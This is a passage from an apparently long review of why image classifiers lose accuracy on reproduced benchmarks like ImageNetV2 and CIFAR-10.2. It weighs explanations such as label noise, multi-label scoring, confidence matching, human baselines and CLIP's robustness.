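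The two teams disagree less than it might seem, because both attribute most of the drop to a difference in the images. Engstrom's team has identified one specific cause, which builders of future test sets could avoid by setting some votes aside or modelling the noise. Whether to blame the models or the test set depends on what one expected of the models. The 11.7-point figure is about three times too high as a measure of how much accuracy falls on images that people find just as easy to recognise, but it is correct as a measure of how models cope with a new and slightly less tidy collection of Flickr photographs.

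*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), co-written by Recht, Schmidt and Shankar from the first team, still treats ImageNetV2 as one of several natural shifts that a good classifier ought to withstand. That position is stronger if people can withstand the shift. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) found that five trained people were as accurate on the new images as on the old ones, to within a percentage point. If a lower selection frequency made images harder for everyone, these people should have lost accuracy too. But they had practised on the classes and took a median of 26 seconds per image, so they were less likely to misjudge an unclear picture than a Mechanical Turk worker scanning a grid of 48 images.

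Other researchers have accepted the correction to different degrees. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), a study of how to adapt models to damaged images, lists noisy selection frequencies as a main source of the drop. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) still called the reasons for the drop unclear. It introduced a tool that describes the differences between two collections of images, and reported, for example, that the "dining table" class in ImageNetV2 has substantially more pictures of people posing for the camera. The paper also suggests that the later date of the photographs may have contributed to the drop. This is a plausible source of some of the remaining points, but a list of visible differences doesn't show how much each one lowers accuracy.

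A picture of people posing around a table also contains other things that ImageNet has classes for. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) gives such multi-label images, rather than noisy votes, as a primary explanation of the drop. The two explanations may overlap. Workers were told to mark any image that contained the object, whatever else was in it, but they could easily miss the object in a crowded scene, which would lower the picture's selection frequency. Some of the 8.1 points that Engstrom's team attributes to selection frequency may therefore be the same points that others attribute to missing labels, so the two shares can't simply be added.

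## The view that single labels exaggerate the loss

If ImageNet labels a photograph of a golden retriever with a ball in its mouth only as "tennis ball", the benchmark counts "golden retriever" as a mistake. Multi-label images like this one lower models' scores on any ImageNet test set. They can explain a drop in accuracy on a reproduced test set only if it contains more of these images than the original, or if models predict the recorded label less often for the ones it contains.

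Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report in *Re-assessing ImageNet* that about 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the original validation images. They conclude that most of the reported drop in accuracy comes from single-label scoring and that models recognise the new pictures about as well as the old ones.

A simple formula shows how large this effect could be. If a model's accuracy differs between single-label and multi-label images, a change in their proportions costs it

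(new multi-label share − old multi-label share) × (accuracy on single-label images − accuracy on multi-label images)

If a model scores 85% on single-label images and 65% on multi-label ones, a rise of 32 percentage points in the multi-label share lowers its overall accuracy by 0.32 × 20, or 6.4 points, more than half of the average drop on ImageNetV2. Real models score lower on images with more labels, but this is partly because cluttered images are harder under any scoring.

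### Where the extra labels came from

The two shares come from different relabelling projects. For the original images, Anzaku and colleagues used the ReaL ("reassessed") labels, which Beyer and colleagues introduced in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). To create these labels, Beyer and colleagues used a group of trained classifiers to generate eight candidates for each image, and people decided which applied.

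Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe relabelling ImageNetV2 in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. A single strong classifier, EVA-02, proposed 20 labels per image instead of eight, to reduce the risk of missing a valid one. Fourteen annotators worked in pairs, each pair taking one of seven batches, and ticked every proposed label they thought fitted. If the two disagreed at all, or if their choices left out the benchmark's own label, the image went to a more experienced annotator. This happened to 6,425 of the 10,000 images. Five people reviewed 1,285 each, starting with the earlier choices already ticked.

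The table gives the number of valid labels per image. Percentages are shares of the images with at least one label.

| Valid labels | Original validation images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,394 (84.1%) | 5,083 (51.5%) |
| 2 | 5,408 (11.5%) | 2,385 (24.2%) |
| 3 | 1,319 (2.8%) | 1,306 (13.2%) |
| 4 | 411 (0.9%) | 628 (6.4%) |
| 5 | 161 (0.3%) | 237 (2.4%) |
| More than 5 | 144 (0.3%) | 232 (2.4%) |

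Some of this difference may come from the annotation procedure. An annotator who chooses from 20 suggestions will probably tick more labels than one who chooses from eight, and a reviewer may leave a doubtful tick in place. The share of images without any label is consistent with this, at 6.3% of the original images (3,163) but only 1.3% of ImageNetV2.

### One picture, three scores

Anzaku and colleagues compare the two test sets using three scores:

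- **Top-1 accuracy** counts an answer as correct only if the model's first choice is the recorded label.
- **ReaL accuracy** counts it as correct if the first choice is any of the valid labels.
- **Average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA)** also asks whether the model finds the other valid labels. If an image has k valid labels, the model's k highest-ranked classes serve as its answer. The researchers score each answer, average the scores over all images with the same number of labels, and then average those group results.

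In the image of the dog with the ball, "golden retriever" and "tennis ball" are both valid labels, and "tennis ball" is the recorded one. A model that ranks "golden retriever" first, "Labrador retriever" second and "tennis ball" third gets 0 for top-1 accuracy and 1 for ReaL accuracy. The subgroup score treats the model's first two choices as its answer, which here contains one valid label and one wrong breed.

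The score for that answer depends on the normalisation. The published formula calculates the share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on which the model's answer and the valid labels agree. They disagree on "Labrador retriever" and "tennis ball", but agree on "golden retriever" and the 997 classes that appear in neither list. The model therefore scores 998 out of 1,000, or 0.998.

Under this formula, a model that got every answer wrong would still score close to 1. An image with k valid labels and k wrong answers has 2k disagreements, so the lowest possible score is 0.998 for an image with one label and 0.990 for an image with five. The minimum averaged over the five groups is 0.994, so no model's scores on the two test sets could differ by more than 0.6 points. Anzaku and colleagues can't have used the formula they print, because they plot subgroup accuracies from about 0.3 to 0.9 and report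 gaps of up to 6 points.

Two other formulas would give scores in the plotted range. The first is the share of valid labels that the model found. The second divides the number of labels in both lists by the number in either. Anzaku and colleagues describe their score as an extension of "example-based accuracy", which is the usual name for the second formula. The table applies each formula to the dog picture, for the ranking above and a better one.

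| Score | "Golden retriever", then "Labrador retriever" | "Golden retriever", then "tennis ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| ReaL accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Subgroup score, as printed | 0.998 | 1 |
| Share of valid labels found | 0.50 | 1 |
| Labels in both lists / labels in either | 0.33 | 1 |

The result also depends on how the groups are averaged. Each label count has the same weight, so the 161 original images with five labels affect the average as much as the 39,394 with one. This removes the effect of label proportions, as intended, but it also means that single-label images, where the recorded answer is least open to dispute, make up only a fifth of the score. If models lost 10 points on those images and none on the others, the average would fall by only 2 points.

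### The reported gaps

In their July 2025 talk, *Understanding the Behavior of DNNs on Replicated Datasets*, Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the range of gaps between the two test sets under each score. The revised version of their paper, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, has the same ranges.

| Score | Gap between the two sets, lowest to highest (points) | Models with a gap below 1 point |
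|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 6 to 14 | none |
| ReaL accuracy | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| Average subgroup multi-label accuracy | 0 to 6 | 4 |

The talk gives the number of models as 350, the 100 with the highest top-1 accuracy plus 250 chosen at random, while both versions of the paper give it as 315, with 215 chosen at random. The ranges and the count of 78 are identical, so the results are probably the same and one of the totals is a mistake.

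The figures don't support the conclusion, in both versions of the paper, that models on average perform "equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2. Under ReaL accuracy, about three quarters of the 315 models still have a gap of at least 1 point, and some have a gap as large as 11. Under the subgroup score, only four models come within 1 point. The revised paper acknowledges that subgroup accuracy is lower on ImageNetV2 for most label counts, so the number of labels doesn't explain the whole drop.

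The better evidence for the single-label view is that ReaL accuracy was similar on the two test sets for images with the same number of valid labels. Its median was slightly higher on the new images with two or more labels. If a label count means the same thing in both sets, models name a valid object about as often in new images as in old ones of the same complexity.

The overall ReaL gap is harder to interpret. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabels the original validation images, calls multi-label scoring "permissive" because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's valid labels. Images with several valid labels give a model more ways to be right, and ImageNetV2 has a larger share of them. ReaL accuracy therefore removes a penalty that fell more heavily on ImageNetV2, but gives that set an advantage instead.

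Top-5 accuracy can test this view without new labels. A model that recognizes both a dog and a ball in an image will usually include both in its top five predictions. If the drop came mainly from models ranking another object in the image first, it should almost disappear under top-5 scoring. Recht and colleagues found an average drop of 8.2 points in top-5 accuracy, compared with 11.8 in top-1. The test is imperfect, since five similar dog breeds could fill the list and exclude the ball, but it suggests that ranking another object first explains a minority of the loss.

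The view also depends on models trained on single labels being able to recognise a second object. To test this, Anzaku and colleagues cut objects out of the original validation images and pasted between two and nine of them onto a black background, which removed any clues from the scene. The best model had a subgroup score of 74.5%. Several others did much better on these collages than their top-1 accuracy would suggest. One version of VOLO, a network whose training includes separate labels for small patches of an image, came 56th by top-1 accuracy and third on the collages. So models learn about more than one object per picture, and top-1 accuracy doesn't capture all of that ability. The collage results don't show whether top-1 accuracy understates it more on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set.

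### Whether the label counts are comparable

Shankar and colleagues had the same experts label samples of 1,000 images from the original and new test sets, which makes the shares of multi-label images easier to compare. They found shares of 30.0% in the original set and 34.4% in the new one. By comparison, the ReaL labels seem to identify only about half of the multi-label images in the original set, while the newer project finds more of them in ImageNetV2 than the experts did. Most of the 32-point difference may therefore come from how the images were labelled.

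A difference of 4.4 points in the share of multi-label images would explain little of the accuracy loss. The invented model above, which is 20 points less accurate on multi-label images, would lose 0.9 points of accuracy. Even a model that got every multi-label image wrong and every other image right would lose only 4.4. Given sampling error, the true difference in share could be as large as about 8.5 points, but no realistic model does so badly on multi-label images. The calculation doesn't rule out a change within the multi-label images, which could each contain more objects in the new set.

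Anzaku and colleagues reply that they labelled whole test sets instead of samples, and that it is unclear which variant of ImageNetV2 the experts used. The variant could matter, because the easier ones contain pictures that more workers had selected. But neither point addresses the difference between eight suggestions and 20.

Labels that a model proposes may also favour models. Annotators mostly judged labels that EVA-02 suggested, with example pictures of each class for reference. If EVA-02 mistook one breed of dog for another, a similar network would probably make the same mistake, and an annotator who doesn't know the breeds might accept it. A label missing from EVA-02's 20 suggestions was much less likely to be accepted as valid. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which relabels 625 of the original classes, also shows annotators 20 model predictions per image.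 It acknowledges that the predictions may introduce bias but reports that they prevented many omissions.

If this bias were equal in both test sets, it would raise both scores and hardly change the gap, but it is probably larger in ImageNetV2, where a stronger model made more suggestions. Annotators could remove most of these doubts by relabelling random samples of both sets, mixed so that they couldn't tell the sets apart, with equal numbers of suggestions from the same models.

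### Wrong labels and missing labels

ReaL-style labels also correct plain mistakes, which are a separate problem. "Tennis ball" is a true but incomplete label for the dog picture, but in other pictures the recorded label describes nothing that is there. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the examples of a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile". A classifier that gives the right answer is always marked wrong on such an image, whereas on a multi-label image it is marked wrong only when it picks the other object.

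Some ImageNet classes also overlap. There are classes for both "screen" and "monitor", and for both "mushroom" and "agaric", a type of mushroom, so an image of a single object can have two valid labels. ReaL accuracy corrects for all of these problems together, so a smaller ReaL gap doesn't show that images with several objects caused the original gap.

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in the original validation set vary widely. Anzaku and colleagues cite one study that found errors in 6% of the images. They also cite a study in which ecologists helped check 13,450 images, mainly of wild animals, and which found errors in 12% of them overall and in more than 90% in some classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* finds no correct ImageNet label for about 5% of the images it covers. All these figures are far above the 0.3% that ImageNet's makers found in their own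 check, partly because later researchers used stricter definitions of an error.

Label errors in the original test set can't lower scores on the reproduced one, so wrong labels can explain part of the accuracy drop only if they are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* shows that errors in the original labels carry over into test sets derived from them. ImageNetV2 could inherit errors through badly defined classes, but not from the labels of individual images, because its images are new.

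*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines wrong labels in ImageNetV2. Its 36 models averaged 72% accuracy on the whole set but only 23% on images that a screen had picked out as likely failures. On those images, 49% of the models' mistakes involved a wrong label. Many correctly labelled images are also hard, since accuracy on the screened images with correct labels was only 45%, though it was low partly because the screen selected for failures. The same kind of screen would also find wrong labels among the original images, so these figures don't show how much label errors contribute to the drop in accuracy.

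Missing second labels are even less likely to have caused the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the instructions for both test sets excluded pictures with two equally prominent objects.

### Matching images by the model's confidence

*Re-assessing accuracy degradation* (Anzaku, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a partly different group, gives another argument that the drop is exaggerated, and this one also applies to CIFAR-10. A classifier assigns each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. On average, models are less confident as well as less accurate on reproduced test sets, so the paper compares only predictions made with similar confidence.

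For each image in the smaller test set, the researchers look for an image in the larger one for which the model gives the same answer with nearly the same probability (within 0.01). They use each image only once. This divides both sets into matched and unmatched images, and they compare accuracy on the matched ones. In a looser version, they match on confidence alone.

They applied the method to 278 CIFAR-10 models and 286 ImageNet models. On average, matching reduced the accuracy gap by 64% for ImageNetV2, 61% for CIFAR-10.1 and 51% for CIFAR-10.2. They reached the same conclusions with tolerances of 0.05 and 0.005 as with 0.01. They infer that models hold up better on the reproductions than earlier work suggested, and that harmless differences between the datasets probably explain much of the drop.

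Their results for one ImageNet model, a version of a network called BEiT, show what the matching does.

| Images | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.57 | 80.58 | 7.99 |
| Matched | 90.27 | 87.69 | 2.58 |
| Unmatched | 88.29 | 56.59 | 31.70 |

About 23% of the new images had no match, as can be calculated from these accuracies. The model was right on little more than half of those images, so the matched comparison leaves out most of the difficulty that needs explaining. They went unmatched because the original set has only 50 images per class, and few of those have any given low confidence score. Across all the ImageNet models, images with lower average confidence went unmatched more often (correlation −0.85).

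Matching images by confidence would hide a difference in difficulty even if every image had a match. Suppose a model is 95% confident on clear images and right on 95% of them, and 50% confident on unclear images and right on half. If 80% of the original images are clear, the model scores 86% on the original test set. If only half of the new images are clear, it scores 72.5% on the new one. Matching by confidence picks equal numbers of clear and unclear images from each set, so the model scores 72.5% on both and the gap disappears. Yet the new test set is harder, and someone who used the model on images like those in it would see more mistakes.

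Engstrom and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on images from the original and new test sets that people find equally clear. Confidence matching instead compares its accuracy on images that it classifies with equal confidence. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals its chance of being right, this comparison will show no gap however hard the new images are. Confidence matching also shrank the gap by 57% for CINIC-10, whose ImageNet pictures clearly differ in kind from those in CIFAR-10. A large reduction therefore can't show that a reproduction is faithful or that the difference between two sets is harmless.

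The results show that models' confidence falls along with their accuracy, which is useful to anyone who can pass doubtful images to a person. But BEiT's remaining gap of 2.58 points means that, at the same confidence, the model is slightly less accurate on the new images. It may be overconfident on unfamiliar pictures, or more of the new images may have wrong or incomplete labels, so that confident, correct answers are counted as mistakes.

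## Whether people and broadly trained models lose accuracy too

If people and models with other training also lose accuracy on the reproduced test sets, the new images are harder in general; otherwise, part of the loss comes from what the usual models learned. So far, trained people have lost almost no accuracy. CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, lost about half as much as a conventional network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

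### Nine students and the hardest CIFAR-10 images

Recht and colleagues ran a small comparison with people as part of their CIFAR-10 project. They ranked the images in each test set by how many models had classified them correctly and took roughly the hardest 5% from each, or 500 original images and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students from three research groups at Berkeley then sorted these images into the ten classes. The images appeared in random order, so the students did not know which set each came from.

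The students averaged about 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones, a gain of 0.8 points before rounding. Four did better on the original images and five on the new ones. On average, they got more than a fifth of the images wrong in both sets, so many of these images are hard for people too, at least at 32 × 32 pixels.

How much this result proves depends on which model is compared with the students. The best CIFAR-10 model made about 160 mistakes on the 10,000 original images and 90 on the 2,000 new ones. If all of these mistakes were on the selected images, the model would score 68% on the old selection and 22% on the new one. The students showed no drop that large. VGG, however, made about 700 and 300 mistakes, more than the number of selected images in either set. It may have failed on nearly all the selected images in both sets, and if so, it would show no drop on them either.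 Most of the extra images that VGG gets wrong in the new set lie outside the hardest 5%, and the students never saw them.

The study also used only 115 new images, so each student's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Adding students doesn't help much because they all saw the same images. Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary.

### Five trained people on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test for people because few can name its thousand classes or tell apart its more than 100 breeds of dog. Shankar and colleagues spent about a year on a comparison that was fair to people.

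They first decided which answers to accept. Three of them judged as right or wrong each of the 182,597 distinct top predictions that 72 models made on 20,000 original validation images and 20,683 images from the three versions of ImageNetV2. An image could therefore have several correct labels. This resembles the multi-label scoring of Anzaku and colleagues, except that here the same people applied the same procedure to both test sets.

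Five of the study's authors then trained for the test on 3,000 original validation images that they did not use again. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. None of the training images came from ImageNetV2, so any benefit from practice should have favoured the original set.

In the test, each person labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 new ones, shuffled together, over 28 days. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. AdvProp and FixRes are two of the strongest networks in the study, and FixRes had been trained on a billion Instagram images. Because of rounding, some drops differ by 0.1 from the gap between the two accuracies shown.

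| Participant | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

High starting scores, which leave little room for a large drop, don't explain why people lost so little accuracy. Person D and FixRes started with almost the same score, but FixRes lost more than six times as many points. Person A started below both AdvProp and FixRes but lost less than 1 point.

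Accepting several labels makes the networks' drop look smaller in points without making them noticeably more robust. Their drops of 5 to 8 points are smaller than the usual top-1 drops of 11 or 12, which seems to support the single-label view. But multi-label scoring also raises all the scores, and there are fewer points to lose near 100%. On the probit scale, the three networks lost 0.31, 0.33 and 0.44 units, an average of about 0.36, which is much the same as the loss under top-1 scoring. The people lost about 0.05 units on average.

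With 1,000 images from each set, one person's measured drop is uncertain by about 2 points either way. People's true drop on the new images might be 2 points, but a drop of 6 points, like FixRes's, would be hard to reconcile with these scores.

### Memory, time and the number of people

Three of the five had already seen the test images while judging the models' predictions. They waited six months before training but might still have remembered some images. The other two, persons D and E, had not seen the images and lost 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

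The participants also decided which of their own answers were right, which is a less obvious problem. People gave some labels that no model had predicted, so the group had to review those after the test. To limit bias, they hid each person's answers and mixed in random model predictions. But a wrong answer could still pass if they all misunderstood the same class. That would raise human scores on both sets, and it would hide a drop only if such cases were more common among the new images.

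Five people who wrote a guide to ImageNet are not typical of the public. Shankar and colleagues claim only that a classifier that scores the same on both sets must be possible, since these people did so. That claim doesn't need a large sample. They leave open whether people with less training would be equally robust.

The time people took may matter more. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image and as much as 40 minutes on some, whereas a network does the same amount of computation for every image. The group's median labelling time was a minute or less for 756 of the original images and 714 of the new ones, a slightly larger difference than chance would usually produce. The new images may therefore be a little harder for people too, and people may make up for it by looking longer. This would fit Engstrom and colleagues' finding that Mechanical Turk workers recognised the new images somewhat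 less often when scanning them in a grid.

Extra time can't be the whole explanation, though. On the images that people labelled within a minute, ResNet-50 still lost 7.2 points and FixRes lost 3.9, while no person lost more than 1.0.

People and networks also fail on different images. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 images, 19 of them from object classes. Only two images were in both groups. On the original images of objects, four of the five people scored above 98% and the fifth scored 97%, while FixRes scored 95.0% on these and 89.1% on the new ones. The new images are harder mainly in ways that affect networks. The difficulty model, which ranks images on a single scale, may work well for networks, but it would need a different scale for people.

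### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Testing whether other training makes networks behave more like people requires comparing models of different accuracy, and the size of the drop alone can make that comparison misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, yet the second is more accurate on both test sets.

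The paper therefore compares each model with ordinary models of the same original accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − accuracy predicted from the original test set

The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet in the standard way. The paper fits its line on a transformed scale, but the untransformed line from Recht and colleagues illustrates how the measure works. On that line, a model with 80% accuracy on the original images should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6%, on ImageNetV2. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.4 points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

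A training method can give a model positive effective robustness while making it less accurate on both the original and the new images. Suppose a method lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original images and from 68.6% to 62% on the new ones. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images for a model at 70% on the originals, so the model's effective robustness is now 4.5 points. The paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images that a method causes.

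The paper applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which were specially designed or trained to be robust. Most of these methods had little or no effect on reproduced and other naturally varied test sets. Robustness to artificial blur, noise or fog correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and robustness to deliberately misleading pixel changes had almost no correlation with it (−0.05).

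Training on more data sometimes helped, but not much. Among the more accurate models, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A network trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection was 1.1 points above the line, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection was 0.2 points below the line.

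Cutting the ordinary ImageNet training data to as little as one thirty-second of its images made networks less accurate but didn't move them off the line either. The number of images therefore doesn't seem to determine robustness, at least over this range.

### A network that learned from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, behaved differently. It learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts so that an image and its own caption get similar lists, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a whippet", and picks the phrase whose list best matches the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled ImageNet pictures.

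*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and compared it with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on the original validation images. The table also includes a linear probe, a version of CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet labels. The losses on the probit scale are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (probit units) |
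|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 11.9 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 6.1 | 0.19 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 85.4 | 75.9 | 9.5 | 0.35 |

The first two models are easy to compare because they start at the same accuracy. CLIP scored 5.8 points higher on the new images, which removed about half of the drop. OpenAI says in *CLIP*, the post announcing the model, that CLIP closes the robustness gap by up to 75%, but that figure covers several test sets, some of them much less similar to ImageNet. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) found the same advantage for ALIGN and BASIC, two other networks trained on images and text, which also lay above the line when plotted against about 200 ImageNet-trained models.

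CLIP lost less accuracy than ResNet-101, which suggests that the new images were not equally hard for every classifier. But CLIP still lost 6 points, far more than the trained people did. Either the new images are somewhat harder for networks of this kind, or the CLIP researchers had tuned the model to the old test set. They acknowledge in their paper that they repeatedly checked scores on validation sets while developing it, so the zero-shot model is not completely free of adaptation.

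Training CLIP's final layer on ImageNet (a linear probe) raised its accuracy on the original test set by 9.2 points but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 by only 5.8. On the probit scale, the adapted model lost exactly as much accuracy between the two test sets as ResNet-101, so it no longer had an advantage on ImageNetV2. The final layer may have learned patterns that hold less often in ImageNetV2 than in the original, such as which of several objects in a picture the ImageNet label usually names.

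Another explanation is that the zero-shot score understates how well CLIP recognises the images. A class name such as "nail" can mislead it whether the picture is old or new, just as it misled the Mechanical Turk workers. Suppose that the zero-shot model sees as well as the adapted one but loses a fixed share of its correct answers to such confusions over names. To fall from 85.4% to 76.2% on the original images, it must lose about 11% of them. Losing the same share on ImageNetV2 would leave it with

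75.9 × 76.2 / 85.4 = 67.7%

That is 3.4 points better than ResNet-101, although the underlying recognition in this example is no more robust. The remaining 2.4 points would be CLIP's real advantage. The calculation is rough because confusion over names may not be equally common in both sets, but it shows why effective robustness can exaggerate the benefit of zero-shot classification.

Studies of other shifts also find that training on ImageNet reduces CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) examined five test sets derived from ImageNet and found that further training on ImageNet made CLIP models less robust, though still clearly more robust than ordinary networks. Some of those test sets contain sketches or artistic renditions, where broad training probably helps more than it does on a close copy of ImageNet.

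### Models that never trained on CIFAR-10

Miller and colleagues used zero-shot classification on CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of harder images from the effect of training on the original collection. They tested networks trained on ImageNet on enlarged CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 images, restricting predictions to classes that correspond to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The networks had not been trained on either collection, so their training gave them no particular advantage on the original. They also could not benefit from the near-copies of test images in CIFAR-10's training set.

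The networks' scores on the two test sets, plotted against each other, lay on a different line from those of models trained on CIFAR-10. This line was closer to equal accuracy, but still below it. Miller and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops partly because training on CIFAR-10 favours its own test set and partly because the reproduction is harder for current methods. Tuning to the CIFAR-10 test images is very unlikely to explain the second part, because no one had fitted these networks to CIFAR-10. This is some of the best evidence that a difference between the images causes part of the drop.

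The warning about CLIP's class names also applies here. The networks may make some errors that have little to do with how hard a picture is, for instance because they learned from large photographs rather than enlarged thumbnails. Such errors would occur in both sets and bring the two scores closer together, so the new line may make the contribution of CIFAR-10 training look larger than it is.

Two CLIP models, used zero-shot, lay slightly above the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 but below the line for the ImageNet networks. Training CLIP's final layer on CIFAR-10 moved the models closer to the ordinary line, much as training on ImageNet did in the other experiment. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on the whole CIFAR-10 task returned to the ordinary line, so broad training doesn't guarantee effective robustness if a model is then adapted to a narrow dataset.

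### Whether the training images make the difference

CLIP loses less accuracy than a conventional ImageNet network, but the two differ in too many ways for a single comparison to show why. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the language used during training, the phrases used at test time, and the training objective, which matches images with captions.

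They ruled out the number of images because in earlier experiments, training on smaller random samples of the same data had left effective robustness unchanged. To test language, they needed images with both class labels and captions, so they traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They trained one network on these captions, as CLIP does, and another with the same image component on the class labels. Both networks saw the same images, so any difference in robustness had to come from how they learned.

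The caption-trained networks roughly followed the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from language did not make them robust. *Interpreting CLIP* reports the same for CLIP models trained on these captions.

Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping the broader images but removing most of the language. They first trained a network on only the pictures from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used any match as an ordinary label, so a caption that mentioned a church gave the label "church". This network contained no language model, but it performed about as well as one trained on the same photographs using CLIP's method. In further experiments, the phrases used at test time and the training objective made little difference.

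Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness depends almost entirely on its training images. Captions help indirectly by letting researchers use varied images without paying people to label them all.

The experiments support the part of this conclusion about language better than the part about image variety. They show that changing the collection changes robustness, but not which property of the collection is responsible. "More diverse" could mean more viewpoints, more backgrounds, other ways of choosing pictures or less careful filtering. One network trained on 300 million Google images failed, so a very large collection from outside ImageNet is not enough by itself to make a model robust.

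The models trained on ImageNet captions were also weak. The best scored 31.5% on the original validation images and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, far below CLIP's 76.2% and 70.1%. Language might contribute more when a network is larger and is trained on more text. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses these experiments and agrees that comparisons must control for the training data, but still calls it an open question which of CLIP's features make it so robust.

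### Whether the training data contained the test images

CLIP's training set of 400 million web images could easily include some of the test images. ImageNetV2 consists of Flickr photographs from 2012 to 2014, which were online long before anyone trained CLIP. If CLIP had memorised more of the new images than of the old ones, it would lose less accuracy for a reason unrelated to robustness.

The CLIP researchers searched their training data for near-copies of images from 35 test collections. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a model's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Explaining the result on ImageNetV2 would require far more overlap. ResNet-101 got 35.7% of the new images wrong, so to gain 5.8 points through memory alone, a similar model would need to have memorised about 16% of ImageNetV2 and none of the original images. This estimate also assumes that the captions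 supplied the right class names.

Training images that merely resemble the test images could also help CLIP. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites an experiment in which CLIP remained strongly robust after researchers removed training images similar to the test data. Copies and close matches therefore probably account for little of CLIP's advantage.

This problem is more serious for later models. ImageNetV2 has been public since 2019, the original validation images have been public even longer, and developers now train on much larger web collections. A small drop in such a model's accuracy would mean little unless its developers had searched the training data for copies of both test sets.

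### Whether the drop has shrunk since

CLIP's scores date from 2021 and should not be taken to represent the strongest image models in 2026. In the 2025 results from Anzaku and colleagues, top-1 accuracy still fell by 6 to 14 points. Some of these models lost less than the 10 to 14 points that convolutional networks lost in 2019, but none had eliminated the drop under ordinary scoring.

A model can lose fewer points simply because its accuracy was higher to begin with. BEiT, the network in the confidence-matching example, fell from 88.6% to 80.6%, a drop of 8.0 points, compared with 10.7 for PNASNet Large. If BEiT had lost 0.354 probit units, the shift from the worked example that fitted the older networks, it would have scored 80.3%, only 0.3 points below its actual score. BEiT recognises many more images than the older networks, but by this measure it is hardly less sensitive to the change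 of test set.

The same check would show whether a more recent model has made real progress. A model that has should score higher on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the original test set, and should keep that advantage after its developers remove copies of the test images from its training data. If the model classifies images zero-shot, the comparison would also have to allow for errors caused by class names.

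## Whether reproductions of other test sets show the same loss

Researchers have rebuilt test sets for handwritten digits, reading comprehension, names in news text, school arithmetic and programming. Accuracy losses range from a fraction of a point to more than 20 points, and on some of these sets the strongest models lose nothing. This suggests that repeating a collection protocol does not in itself lower accuracy. Benchmarks designed to be harder than a predecessor are not evidence on this question, because their makers intended lower scores.

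### Digits recovered from an archive

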